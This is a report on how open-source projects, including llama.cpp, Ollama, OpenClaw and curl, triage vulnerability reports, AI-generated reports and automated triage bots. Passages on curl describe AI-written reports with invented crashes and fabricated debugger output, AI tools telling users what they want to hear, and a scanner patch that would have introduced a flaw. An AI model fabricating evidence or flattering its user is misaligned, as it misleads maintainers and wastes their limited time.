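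Some published advisories still contain the reviewers' notes. OSV's *GHSA-4g5x-2jfc-xm98* (2026) reproduces one about OpenClaw's plugin for the messaging service Tlon. The plugin ignored the normal limits on the size and number of downloaded media files, so an attacker could fill the user's disk. Under the heading "Current Maintainer Triage", the reviewers list the status as "narrow" and the "normalized severity" as low because the attack could only exhaust resources, and only through a plugin.

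The same record has a CVSS score of 6.3, which is medium. The damage is limited, but the score is that high because a stranger could carry out the attack over the network without an account or a victim's help. OpenClaw's severity guide starts from the trust boundary instead, and puts narrow denial of service in the lowest category. Both ratings are reasonable, but users are more likely to see the higher one. GitHub's database, which many scanners draw on, lists the flaw as moderate, while the maintainers' lower rating appears only in the text.

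Reports can also be misclassified. The GitHub entry lists the flaw under a category for uploads of dangerous file types. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41408* (2026), a record for the same flaw supplied by the security company VulnCheck, uses the category for missing limits on resources, which fits much better. The advisory also ends with the note "draft looks ready for final maintainer disposition or publication". Somebody evidently published the working notes as they were, which gives outsiders an unusual view of the decision but also suggests that nobody had time to edit them.

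Steinberger criticised CVSS in the talk for ignoring how people use the software. One flaw with the maximum score let a device with reduced permissions gain full permissions. Steinberger argued that hardly anyone uses reduced permissions, since most people have either full access to an OpenClaw installation or none. This is a good reason to repair other flaws first, but a weaker reason to lower the published rating, because the few people who rely on reduced permissions need to know that the protection failed.

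The curl project now sorts security reports mainly by severity. Since 26 October 2026, reporters have had to file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues, and only high and critical ones stay private, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity, so most reports should now reach a public tracker where anyone can help. Reporters who are unsure can still ask the maintainers privately to decide. As with llama.cpp's rule on server crashes, a reporter may mistake a serious flaw for a minor one.

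### vLLM's team and llama.cpp's volunteers

vLLM assigns triage to a vulnerability management team. vLLM's documentation names its four members: Simon Mo, Russell Bryant, Juan Pérez de Algaba and Huzaifa Sidhpurwala. They evaluate reports, coordinate with reporters and developers, write the advisories and arrange for each to appear together with a fixed release. They prefer to keep all discussion in the private GitHub report, but a reporter with an urgent problem can email any of them directly. This makes it clear who has to answer. A report is less likely to wait because each maintainer expects another to take it.

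A team of four would still struggle with OpenClaw's queue. In a six-hour day spent on nothing else, they could fully review between 3 and 12 reports. They also depend on other developers for repairs. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek_OSTIF offered to arrange an outside review, which would have produced more findings for the same developers to fix. A maintainer welcomed the idea but said that vLLM most needed people to help address the issues.

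llama.cpp's January policy names no such team. It does include a note inviting collaborators to help review private reports. The invitation is addressed to people who already have a role in the project. This is sensible, since a stranger with access to the private queue could read about every unpatched flaw, but it means that new reviewers must come from the group that already writes and checks the code. If the project had disabled private reporting by July, as *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation* states, the invitation probably didn't bring in enough reviewers.

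### What maintainers say about workload and burnout

In a 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of submitted code changes are low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. Maintainers of these large projects ranked burnout as their top concern, while those on smaller projects worried most about code quality.

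The survey covered code changes, so it provides no direct evidence about security reports. But the same people often review both, so time spent on bad code changes leaves less for vulnerabilities. Josh Lehman, a maintainer of OpenClaw, told GitHub that some contributors to the project had several hundred proposed changes open at once. His colleague Sally O'Malley described maintainers telling the others that they were taking a few hours off.

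The percentages are rough estimates based on respondents' impressions, and they combine low-quality work with AI-generated work, some of which is good. Zorz doesn't say how the Foundation recruited participants, and people tired of bad submissions may have been more willing to answer. Even with a random sample of 234, a result such as "half of respondents agree" could be off by about six percentage points in either direction, and by more for subgroups such as maintainers of large projects.

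Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, although they have more contributors to share the work. One likely reason is that most contributors can't take on reviews. Someone who has made a single improvement to the documentation counts towards the 50, but can't judge whether a memory error is exploitable and wouldn't have access to the private reports.

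## AI-written reports and automated triage

Reporters increasingly use AI to find and describe flaws, and maintainers have begun using it to sort the reports they receive. The fullest public record of how AI changed incoming reports comes from curl, a project outside machine learning, because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by May 2026 he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

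### Two waves of AI reports at curl

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) states that curl received three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers shared the work. Assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of them.

Some reports were entirely fabricated. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one that described a crash that doesn't occur, attributed it to a nonexistent function, and included made-up debugger output as evidence.

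The share of curl's submissions that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg wanted to remove the reward for made-up reports, so curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But HackerOne, which hosted the programme, told him that Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and had seen no meaningful increase in reports. Other projects may therefore have had a smaller problem than curl's 2025 figures suggest.

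Reports fell in February, when curl also switched to GitHub's private form. The form frustrated the team, partly because they couldn't publish rejected reports, label AI slop, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March. Reports soon arrived faster than ever, and they were much better.

The table compares the two periods. The April average of one report every 20 hours comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, and the April confirmed share comes from Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. The 2025 column uses the midpoint of three to four reports a week, and the last two rows are calculated from the first two.

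| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Under 5% | 15–16% |
| Vulnerabilities a week | Under 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Other reports a week | Over 3.3 | 7.1 |

The team had at least seven times as many real vulnerabilities to fix and announce each week, and it still had twice as many other reports to deal with.

According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, even though AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that described ordinary bugs at about 43% earlier in the year. If another 15–16% were vulnerabilities, that still leaves roughly four reports in ten that were neither, many of them presumably duplicates.

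The end of the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself. AI models got better over the same months, and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. None of the projects he lists is a machine learning library. MLflow and Apache had complained of poor AI-written reports from huntr, which paid for them, so bounties may still attract bad reports.

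Ignoring every report that AI helped with, as some of Stenberg's readers urge, could mean missing serious flaws. A report that arrived in time for curl's October release described a high-severity flaw, the project's first since 2023, and the team brought the release forward by a few weeks to fix it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). AI had probably helped with this report, since it had helped with every recent one.

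To get some relief, the curl team also refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg recalls that everyone felt better within days. When the month ended, he knew of no resulting attack but said it was too early to tell. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, copied the idea for three weeks from 17 September, and no emergency arose. A pause lets people rest, but the flaws stay in the code and finders can wait to report them. In mid-October, curl received about 10 reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. This surge prompted the rule that sends low- and medium-severity flaws to the public tracker.

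### Why a better report can take longer to judge

A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function by searching the code for its name. A competent report describes something the software does and includes a script that demonstrates it, so the maintainer has to check that behaviour against the project's threat model. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to check and finds that the better ones take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

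Reports to curl now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, which makes them more work to triage. Stenberg wishes reporters would at least write a short opening paragraph themselves. Several people may also run the same tools and send long, detailed reports of the same bug. Robinson told Axios that many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer follow-up questions. Some may not have read the report at all, since an agent such as OpenClaw can independently search a project for bugs and submit what it finds.

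An experiment at curl separates accuracy about code from accuracy about security. In October 2026 a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email delivered 45 of them, about as many reports as curl had received in three months of 2025. Stenberg and his colleagues reached these verdicts:

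| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards. Its proposed patch would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability.

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only five were vulnerabilities, as the email's subject line had called them. Part of the gap arose because the curl team had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Most described theoretical problems that no user had run into, and Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

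Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that AI tools tend to give users what they ask for even when it isn't there. False alarms are also far more likely in languages such as C and C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer. Llama.cpp and much of PyTorch's core use those languages.

Scanning code with AI now costs far less than checking the findings. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security: an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. Contrast sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the cost of noisy scans, but the arithmetic holds for anyone who pays engineers about $72 an hour.

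### What machine learning projects automate

OpenClaw uses a bot called ClawSweeper to review its public issues and proposed code changes. The bot writes a report on each item, posts a comment, and can then close the item. It runs up to 50 copies of OpenAI's coding agent Codex at once, according to Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day*.

The bot may close an item for only five reasons. Remote OpenClaw's *How ClawSweeper Closes OpenClaw Issues Without Closing the Wrong Things* lists them from the project's documentation. The right-hand column gives hypothetical but plausible mistakes.

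| Permitted reason | How the bot could dismiss a real security problem |
|---|---|
| The newest code already contains the change | The latest release may still lack it |
| The bot can't reproduce the problem on the newest code | The flaw may depend on hardware, settings or timing that the bot didn't try |
| The request belongs on ClawHub as an add-on | The add-on may depend on a weakness in OpenClaw itself |
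| The text is too incoherent to act on | A hurried writer, or one with little English, may have found a real flaw |
| The issue is over 60 days old and lacks the data to verify it | Perhaps nobody asked the reporter for the data |

OpenClaw has some safeguards against mistaken closures. According to a copy of the documentation on CodeKK, its ClawSweeper bot closes an item only with high confidence and only if nobody has changed the item since the review. Contributors can also ask for another review. Because ClawSweeper handles public items, a mistake is most likely to affect people who reported a security problem publicly.

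How often the bot makes such mistakes is unknown. On 1 May 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *ClawSweeper Dashboard* counted 15,595 archived records of closed items and 19 failed or stale reviews. The 19 are reviews that the bot didn't complete or that had gone out of date, so that figure doesn't measure wrong decisions. If 1% of the closures were wrong, that would be about 156 items, though most would have no bearing on security. Counting requests for another review would give only a minimum, because many people leave without making one after a bot closes their issue.

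Maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, used an AI agent to investigate old issues but decided themselves which ones to close. The agent put its evidence in a queue, which the maintainers reviewed over several weeks. The project's *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* reports 1,462 closures, including some outside the review. The most common reasons were that the problem had already been fixed (37%), the issue was a duplicate (19%) or the software was behaving as expected (16%). The maintainers also set up an automatic comment that tells people how to reopen an issue. The review was slower than ClawSweeper, which closed about 4,000 issues in a day, but it gave a person the chance to catch each error.

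Simpler bots carry similar risks. A stale-issue bot closes threads after a set period without activity, so it can close a report just because the maintainers haven't replied. If a labelling bot fails to mark a post as security-related, the people who handle vulnerabilities may never see it. Even the best model that Nguyen and colleagues trained to recognise security posts made mistakes, so a project using a similar labeller would need to keep reading some of the unlabelled posts.

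Code scanners mainly err by raising false alarms, so their operators add filters. The security company Trend Micro used an AI agent to search 19,000 servers that connect models to outside tools. According to Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, the agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent, built on the same model, removed about one in seven as obvious hallucinations. A third agent, built on a different model, then checked a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining findings and kept 438, or 19%.

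Either the first two agents had let through many false alarms, or the third discarded many real flaws. Trend Micro's researchers reviewed by hand the 438 findings that the third agent kept. That review can show how many false alarms remained, but only checking the 1,849 rejected findings could show how many real vulnerabilities were lost, which is the figure a project most needs if it automates triage.

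### How many real reports a filter loses

A hypothetical filter makes the tradeoff concrete. Suppose a project lets an AI tool close every report that it considers invalid, and three numbers describe the situation:

- p, the prevalence, is the share of incoming reports that describe real vulnerabilities.
- s, the sensitivity, is the share of real reports that the filter lets through.
- f, the false-positive rate, is the share of invalid reports that it lets through.

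For N reports:

- Real reports lost = N × p × (1 − s)
- Reports left for people to review = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

If about 15% of reports are real, as at curl in April, 1,000 reports include about 150 real ones. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% would pass 135 of these and reject 15. It would also pass 170 of the 850 others, so people would have 305 reports to read instead of 1,000.

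Robinson estimates two to eight hours per report, so closing the other 695 automatically would save between 1,390 and 5,560 hours. That is 93 to 371 hours for each vulnerability missed, and probably nearer the lower figure, since people can dismiss many bad reports quickly.

The table shows the same filter at three levels of prevalence. The last column treats OpenClaw's published reports, 41% of those it received by the end of April, as the real ones.

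| Per 1,000 reports | curl, 2025 (5%) | curl, April 2026 (15%) | OpenClaw (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reports lost | 5 | 15 | 41 |
| Reports left to review | 235 | 305 | 487 |
| Share of closures that are wrong | 0.7% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three columns, but it does more harm and saves less work as the reports improve. A project that adopted such a filter in 2025, when projects were receiving large numbers of invented reports, would have good reason to reconsider it now. If OpenClaw had applied the filter to all 1,309 of its reports, it would have closed about 54 that the maintainers went on to publish.

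Such losses are easy to overlook because about 98% of the closures in the middle column are correct. A maintainer who checked 100 of them at random would have an 11% chance of finding no mistakes, and the filter would then appear to make none.

It would be safer to have the filter rank the reports and let people decide which to close. Spending five minutes on each of the 695 rejected reports would take 58 hours, a small part of the time saved, and might recover several of the 15 lost vulnerabilities. Plausible but poorly written reports would still be hard to recognise in five minutes.

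### What projects ask of reporters

Projects can also try to improve reports before they arrive. llama.cpp refuses reports written entirely by AI, which is one of the stricter rules. A ban like this requires maintainers to guess how the reporter worked, while a ban on any AI help would now stop practically every report to curl. After an incident with a fake report, curl instead began requiring reporters to disclose their use of AI, and the telecoms company Swisscom followed, according to Socket's *OSS maintainers demand ability to block Copilot generated issues and PRs*. Disclosure is fairer to careful users of AI, but once every reporter uses AI, it no longer helps maintainers choose which report to read first.

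GitHub applies a more useful test in the bounty programme for its own products. According to an article on longform.social, GitHub welcomes AI but requires a person to review and validate each finding before submission. GitHub can't observe whether anyone did so, but it can reject a report that lacks a proof of concept or relies on an attack that wouldn't work in practice.

Requiring a proof of concept stops reports of invented vulnerabilities, provided that somebody runs it. Producing one used to take real effort, but Stenberg notes that it now takes "just a prompt or two". A proof of concept also can't settle whether a bug is a vulnerability. OSS-Scanner supplied demonstrations with its findings, but curl still classed 80% of the findings as ordinary bugs. The requirement will also exclude some real flaws that are hard to trigger reliably.

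Reporters have to do more work if a patch is required, and how much that helps a project depends on how its maintainers spend their time. Some of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but curl's maintainers more often had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves. A bad patch can also mislead maintainers, like the one that would have created a vulnerability. Many people who can find a flaw don't know the code well enough to fix it, so a strict rule would exclude useful reports.

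Reputation-based limits apply to reporters rather than to individual reports. Stenberg would like to limit how often someone can report and require accounts to be a minimum age, and he expects projects to share more information about how reporters have behaved elsewhere. HackerOne's reputation system was not enough to keep bad reports out of curl's bug bounty. In July 2026, GitHub split its own bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to Hale's (2026) *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

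However, a strict limit delays or turns away newcomers who have found serious flaws. Experienced researchers may also leave if projects can't distinguish them from everyone else. Some may withdraw to private research and invitation-only bounties, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Volunteer projects without money for such bounties would then lose the reporters they most want to keep.

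People have also suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg has decided against this for now because handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

### Checking findings before maintainers see them

The most thorough remedy is for whoever runs the search to pay for the checking as well. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot that they announced in GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). The process had four steps, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026):

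1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code for possible vulnerabilities.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab tested the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific remedy for each real one.
4. The team sent the maintainers a private report.

Six projects took part, including two in AI: AutoGPT, an agent, and FastMCP, a library for connecting models to tools. The others were the web server Caddy, the web framework Express, the image tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. By 15 November 2026 the projects had received 99 reports and fixed 55 of the flaws, so their maintainers had accepted at least 56% of the reports. Fourteen of the fixes had reached users in a release. The other 44 reports may include both rejected reports and flaws still being fixed.

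The manual check took an average of about two days per project. That is about an hour for every report sent if one researcher worked on each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked on it together. Both estimates include time spent on findings that the researchers rejected, which maintainers would otherwise have had to read. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report before starting on a fix, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

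Microsoft used the same scanning system, MDASH, on the Linux kernel. This led to 59 reports, 33 CVE identifiers and 38 merged fixes, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). The researchers also demonstrated eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so these findings were more serious than the trivial ones that annoyed Stenberg.

Maintainers disagree about what they most need from such efforts. A Netty maintainer thinks the bottleneck is now fixing flaws, because that depends on maintainers' limited time. At curl, judging a report usually takes longer than fixing the flaw. They can both be right about their own code. The pilot helped with both tasks by confirming each flaw and suggesting a fix.

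Even a ready-made fix needs a maintainer to review it. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that it reported to 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were pending. The remaining two-thirds had no merged or pending fix, though maintainers had closed some of those reports.

Some coalitions are trying to check reports for many projects at once. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, removes duplicates and sends reports to maintainers in batches. By June 2026 it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation started a similar coalition, Akrites, with a shared response team.

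These schemes depend on sponsors, who choose which projects to help. All six projects in the GitHub pilot already had support from GitHub's security fund, and together their software has more than 20 billion downloads a month. A little-known library for loading model files is unlikely to be chosen, but anyone can run an AI scanner on it and send the maintainer all the results.

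## When maintainers do not answer or disagree

A maintainer may never reply to an accurate, well-written report, or may close it without a fix. In both cases users stay exposed, and the reporter has to decide how long to wait and whom else to tell. The best choice depends on whether the maintainers lack time, don't consider the problem a vulnerability, or never saw the message.

### What a reporter can do next

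Each step in this table takes more control away from the maintainers than the one before, so it makes sense to try the steps in order.

| Step | Risk for users | Risk for the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a reminder | They stay exposed while the reporter waits | One more message for busy people to read |
| 2. Try another contact, such as a maintainer's own email address | The details sit in more mailboxes and could leak | One person gets a report that the rest of the team can't see |
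| 3. Ask a coordinator to make contact | More weeks may pass without a fix or a warning | The coordinator may set a publication date |
| 4. Request a CVE identifier from another CNA | The record may give the wrong versions or severity | Databases copy a record that the maintainers never checked |
| 5. Publish with a warning | Attackers learn about the flaw before a fix exists | Maintainers have to hurry out a fix while users ask questions |

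A reminder after about a week is reasonable, since OpenSSF advises maintainers to acknowledge a report within a day or two. The reminder should repeat the intended publication date and ask the maintainers to confirm receipt. This takes a few seconds, so even an overworked maintainer may do it.

Coordinators such as CERT/CC and Poland's CERT Polska pass the report to the maintainers, negotiate a disclosure date, and publish a notice if the maintainers don't respond. Some can also assign CVE identifiers. A message from a known organisation may stand out in a mailbox full of AI-written reports.

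GitHub usually assigns a CVE identifier at the project's request, so a reporter whose advisory the maintainers have closed must persuade MITRE or another CVE Numbering Authority to assign one. That organisation then depends largely on the reporter for the facts.

A published warning should state which versions the reporter tested, what users can do to protect themselves, and which precautions don't work. In the July 2026 warning about llama.cpp's web interface, Corona (2026) explained that an API key would not protect someone whose browser already had the key.

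Some people publish their findings without first giving maintainers time to respond. *Security Advisory* (2026) describes six problems in llama.cpp's code for reading model files. Its anonymous sender rated one of them critical and posted all six to a public mailing list on 15 May 2026, the same day they were found. The maintainers had no chance to correct the ratings or prepare a release, so users got suggested code changes but no fixed version to install.

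### Cyera's reports to llama.cpp

The security company Cyera took all five steps in some form over 13 months. Its researchers Tokarev and Itach describe ten flaws in llama.cpp and give a dated account of what happened to their reports. Their account gives only the reporters' side, because the closed advisories remain private and no public reply from the maintainers is known.

The table covers the findings for which the researchers give dates or name a fix.

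| Finding | Reported | Response, according to Cyera | State on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked size in a function that prepares a batch of work | 13 July 2025 | Closed on 5 January 2026 without a fix | Apparently unpatched |
| Memory error in the sample Android code | 7 January 2026 | Closed the same day, after a rewrite in December | Partly patched |
| Two related memory errors when an idle server unloads its model | About April 2026 | Closed about May without a fix | Unpatched |
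| Memory error when restoring a saved cache | No date given | None given | Unpatched |
| Reading beyond the end of memory when restoring saved state | No date given | Fixed | Patched |

In total, five of the ten were unpatched on 1 June. (The researchers give the Android flaw an identifier outside the range reserved for the ten, so it isn't clear exactly which findings they counted.)

Cyera asked MITRE for CVE identifiers on 20 October 2025. MITRE issued request numbers over the next two weeks, but these only confirm that it received the requests. Tokarev and Itach say months of follow-up produced no identifiers. MITRE's reasons are unknown. Cyera then turned to VulnCheck, another CNA, which reserved ten identifiers in early May 2026. VulnCheck published the record for one of the server flaws on 6 August, a day before the researchers published their account.

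The 13 months overstate the delay for the most serious findings. The faulty server code didn't exist until 21 December 2025, and Cyera reported it only around April. If the April date is right, the maintainers had at least 98 days before publication, slightly more than the 90 requested in llama.cpp's security policy. The delay was much longer for the batch flaw, which Cyera found still unpatched almost 11 months after reporting it.

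#### Why the maintainers may have closed them

Lost messages can't explain these closures, because somebody had to open each advisory to close it. Scope is a plausible explanation for two of the reports:

- The maintainers had replaced the sample Android code three weeks before Cyera reported it. However, other developers had copied the old sample into their apps, and Tokarev and Itach argue that the new version still doesn't fully protect shared memory.
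- The batch function uses numbers supplied by the program that calls it. A maintainer could reasonably expect that program to check them first, and the researchers themselves advise developers to do so.

On 11 January, four days after closing the Android reports, the maintainers adopted the narrower security policy, which excludes example programs. They may have been clearing pending reports and deciding what to accept in future. But they don't mention Cyera or its findings in the public discussion of the server exclusions, so the timing may be a coincidence.

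Scope is a weaker explanation for the server flaws. On 7 January, the day the maintainers closed the Android reports, they also published CVE-2026-21869, a memory error in the server (GCVE, 2026). ngxson later gave this error as an example of what stays in scope. According to Debian, no fix was available yet. The maintainers were therefore reading private reports and were willing to call this type of error a vulnerability.

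The maintainers may instead have disagreed about the severity. The flaws matter only if the operator has turned on a setting that unloads the model when the server is idle. An attacker also has to send a request during a short interval, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated memory corruption in the server but not a full takeover. A maintainer who expected nothing worse than an occasional crash could have treated the report as denial of service, which the policy excludes.

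VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) goes further than the researchers' demonstration and says that an attacker could run any code. Its CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1 already accounts for the difficult timing, and an otherwise identical flaw that was easy to exploit would score 9.8. CISA's assessment in the same record rates the possible technical impact as "total" but lists no known exploitation.

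A shortage of reviewers could also have played a part. llama.cpp was asking its collaborators to help review private reports even before the January changes. Still, somebody had time to review llama.cpp's *server : free draft/MTP resources on sleep to fix VRAM leak*, a change from late May 2026. It repaired the same shutdown function, which failed to release graphics memory and eventually crashed the server. But more developers can confirm that a server runs out of memory than can judge whether a rare memory error is exploitable.

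The project has handled such reports quickly in the past. In January 2024, the developers of its underlying library received a report of several flaws in model-file handling and patched them within six days (Willison, *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*). The maintainers disclosed the July 2025 flaw in the GGUF parser, with its fix, three days before Cyera's first report (OSV, *CVE-2025-53630*, 2025). Neither case shows how many other reports were waiting at the time.

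#### What users know now

It is unclear whether llama.cpp has since fixed the server flaws. In mid-September, Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* still listed its package as "undetermined", with a note to check. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* is clearer about the state-restoring flaw, listing build b8487 as the first safe version.

VulnCheck's record could also mislead people who use newer builds. It lists the server flaw as affecting builds up to b9060, although Tokarev and Itach still found it in b9445. A scanner that relied on the record would treat b9445 as safe. VulnCheck updated the record a week after publishing it but left the upper limit unchanged. A maintainer who took part in the process could have confirmed which builds were affected.

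Cyera published its own patches for the five unpatched findings. These could save the maintainers some work, but they help few users directly. Someone who runs llama.cpp inside a desktop chat application would have to rebuild it with third-party code. The researchers advise leaving the idle setting off on any server that accepts requests from strangers, which is a more practical precaution.

### Ollama and three different intermediaries

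Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Over about a year, three organisations tried to coordinate reports with its maintainers but eventually published without their cooperation.

| Flaw | Intermediary | First report to Ollama | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malformed download can crash the server | Zero Day Initiative | 28 May 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 406 |
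| The Windows updater can install an attacker's program | CERT Polska, after the finder's own attempts | 27 January 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 92 |
| A malicious model file can expose the server's memory | CERT/CC | 9 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 72 |

#### A report published after 13 months

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026), advisory ZDI-26-403, records three messages to Ollama about the crash and no reply. The initiative asked Ollama to confirm receipt 37 days after reporting the flaw. On 9 September 2025 it announced that it planned to publish the flaw without a fix, and it did so ten months later.

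The initiative gives no reason for that wait. Its usual deadline appears to be 120 days. For example, it reported a different flaw to llama.cpp on 22 May 2026 and set a deadline of 19 September, according to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026). With the same deadline, it could have published the Ollama flaw in late September 2025. If nobody at Ollama was working on a fix, the extra months of secrecy mainly kept operators from taking precautions.

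The advisory that eventually appeared lists no affected versions and recommends only restricting interaction with Ollama. GitLab lists an earlier flaw in Ollama 0.5.11 that also let a faulty model download crash the server through an unchecked array index. The two may be the same bug, but it is hard to tell without version numbers. If they are, the maintainers may have considered the report a duplicate.

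#### The Windows updater

The security company Striga found two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249. The updater didn't check who had made an update, and it could save a downloaded file in the wrong folder. An attacker who controlled the update traffic could therefore install a program that would run every time the user logged in.

In Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, Striga's co-founder described how Striga tried to reach Ollama. Striga wrote to the official security address and got no reply. An email to a maintainer's personal address got one acknowledgement and no further reply. After five weeks Striga handed the case to CERT Polska, which assigned the CVE identifiers. CERT Polska (2026) states that it notified the maintainers early but that they didn't respond with details of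 the flaws or the affected versions.

The Hacker News reported that Striga and CERT Polska published the flaws after a 90-day period ended. Users could protect themselves by turning off automatic downloads, an option Ollama had added in February, but they would later have to install the repaired version by hand.

Publication was probably the right choice here. Other people had already noticed the problem, so secrecy offered less protection, and a simple precaution was available. Ollama's page on huntr lists a 26 March report about missing signature checks in the Windows updater and a 3 April report about unsigned installers.

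*Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) reports that the maintainers merged a fix on 11 May, 12 days after publication. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the fix, though the maintainers may have started work on it earlier. On 12 May, there was still no release containing the fix.

As with llama.cpp, the public record lists too few affected versions. CERT Polska confirmed the flaws in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and warned that others might be vulnerable. Striga later found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0, and Hartmann treats everything up to 0.23.2 as vulnerable. In August, OSV's entry for *CVE-2026-42248* still listed the original range and described the maintainers as unresponsive, months after they had merged the fix.

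#### A warning that may have come after the fix

CERT/CC also failed to reach Ollama. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) warned of a flaw that could expose passwords and other data in a server's memory, and stated that no patch was available. The flaw closely resembles a memory leak that Ollama had fixed in February, 22 days after Cyera reported it. No source confirms that the two are the same.

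If they are, Ollama had released a patch two months before CERT/CC told users that none existed. A one-line reply from Ollama in February could have prevented this confusion, which also created work for others. On 28 July, Sharma (2026), in *CVE-2026-5757 ollama*, asked the person who packages Ollama for the Fedora operating system to check the flaw. The ticket was still open in mid-August and named no fixed version.

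### How to tell the causes apart

Silence alone says little about its cause. A reporter can learn more from how the project treated other reports at the same time.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity | An acknowledgement followed by silence, a long queue, public requests for reviewers | Quick fixes for similar reports | A shorter report, a tested patch, help with reviewing |
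| Disagreement about scope | A closed report and a written exclusion that fits the flaw | Published advisories about similar flaws | Asking for a reason and quoting the promise that the flaw breaks |
| Lost message | No acknowledgement at all, while reports sent another way get answers | Any reply or closure | Another channel or a coordinator |

CERT/CC's unanswered message to Ollama is the one most likely to have been lost. CERT/CC sent it on 9 February, when the maintainers had Cyera's report and were about two weeks from releasing a fix, so they clearly had time for at least one serious vulnerability that month. If CERT/CC's message described the same flaw, they could also have answered it easily. They may still have seen the message and ignored it as a duplicate.

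In Striga's case, the official address may have failed, but one maintainer acknowledged the report from a personal account, so a lost message doesn't explain the later silence. Disagreement about scope is also unlikely, because the maintainers later fixed both flaws. The remaining explanations are that they lacked time or chose to work on other things first.

Ollama's huntr page is tentative evidence that the project is overloaded. Of the 62 reports visible there in May 2026, 42 were duplicates, 14 were pending and six had been withdrawn by their reporters. The page showed no average time for a first response, which suggests that the maintainers didn't use huntr at all. They may have lacked the time or preferred other channels.

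The evidence on Zero Day Initiative's report fits all three causes. Ollama never confirmed receipt, so the report may not have arrived. The maintainers may also have thought a crash was too minor to act on, or already known about the bug. The initiative's record doesn't show which address it used or whether it tried another. A second contact in July 2025 might have revealed the cause within days.

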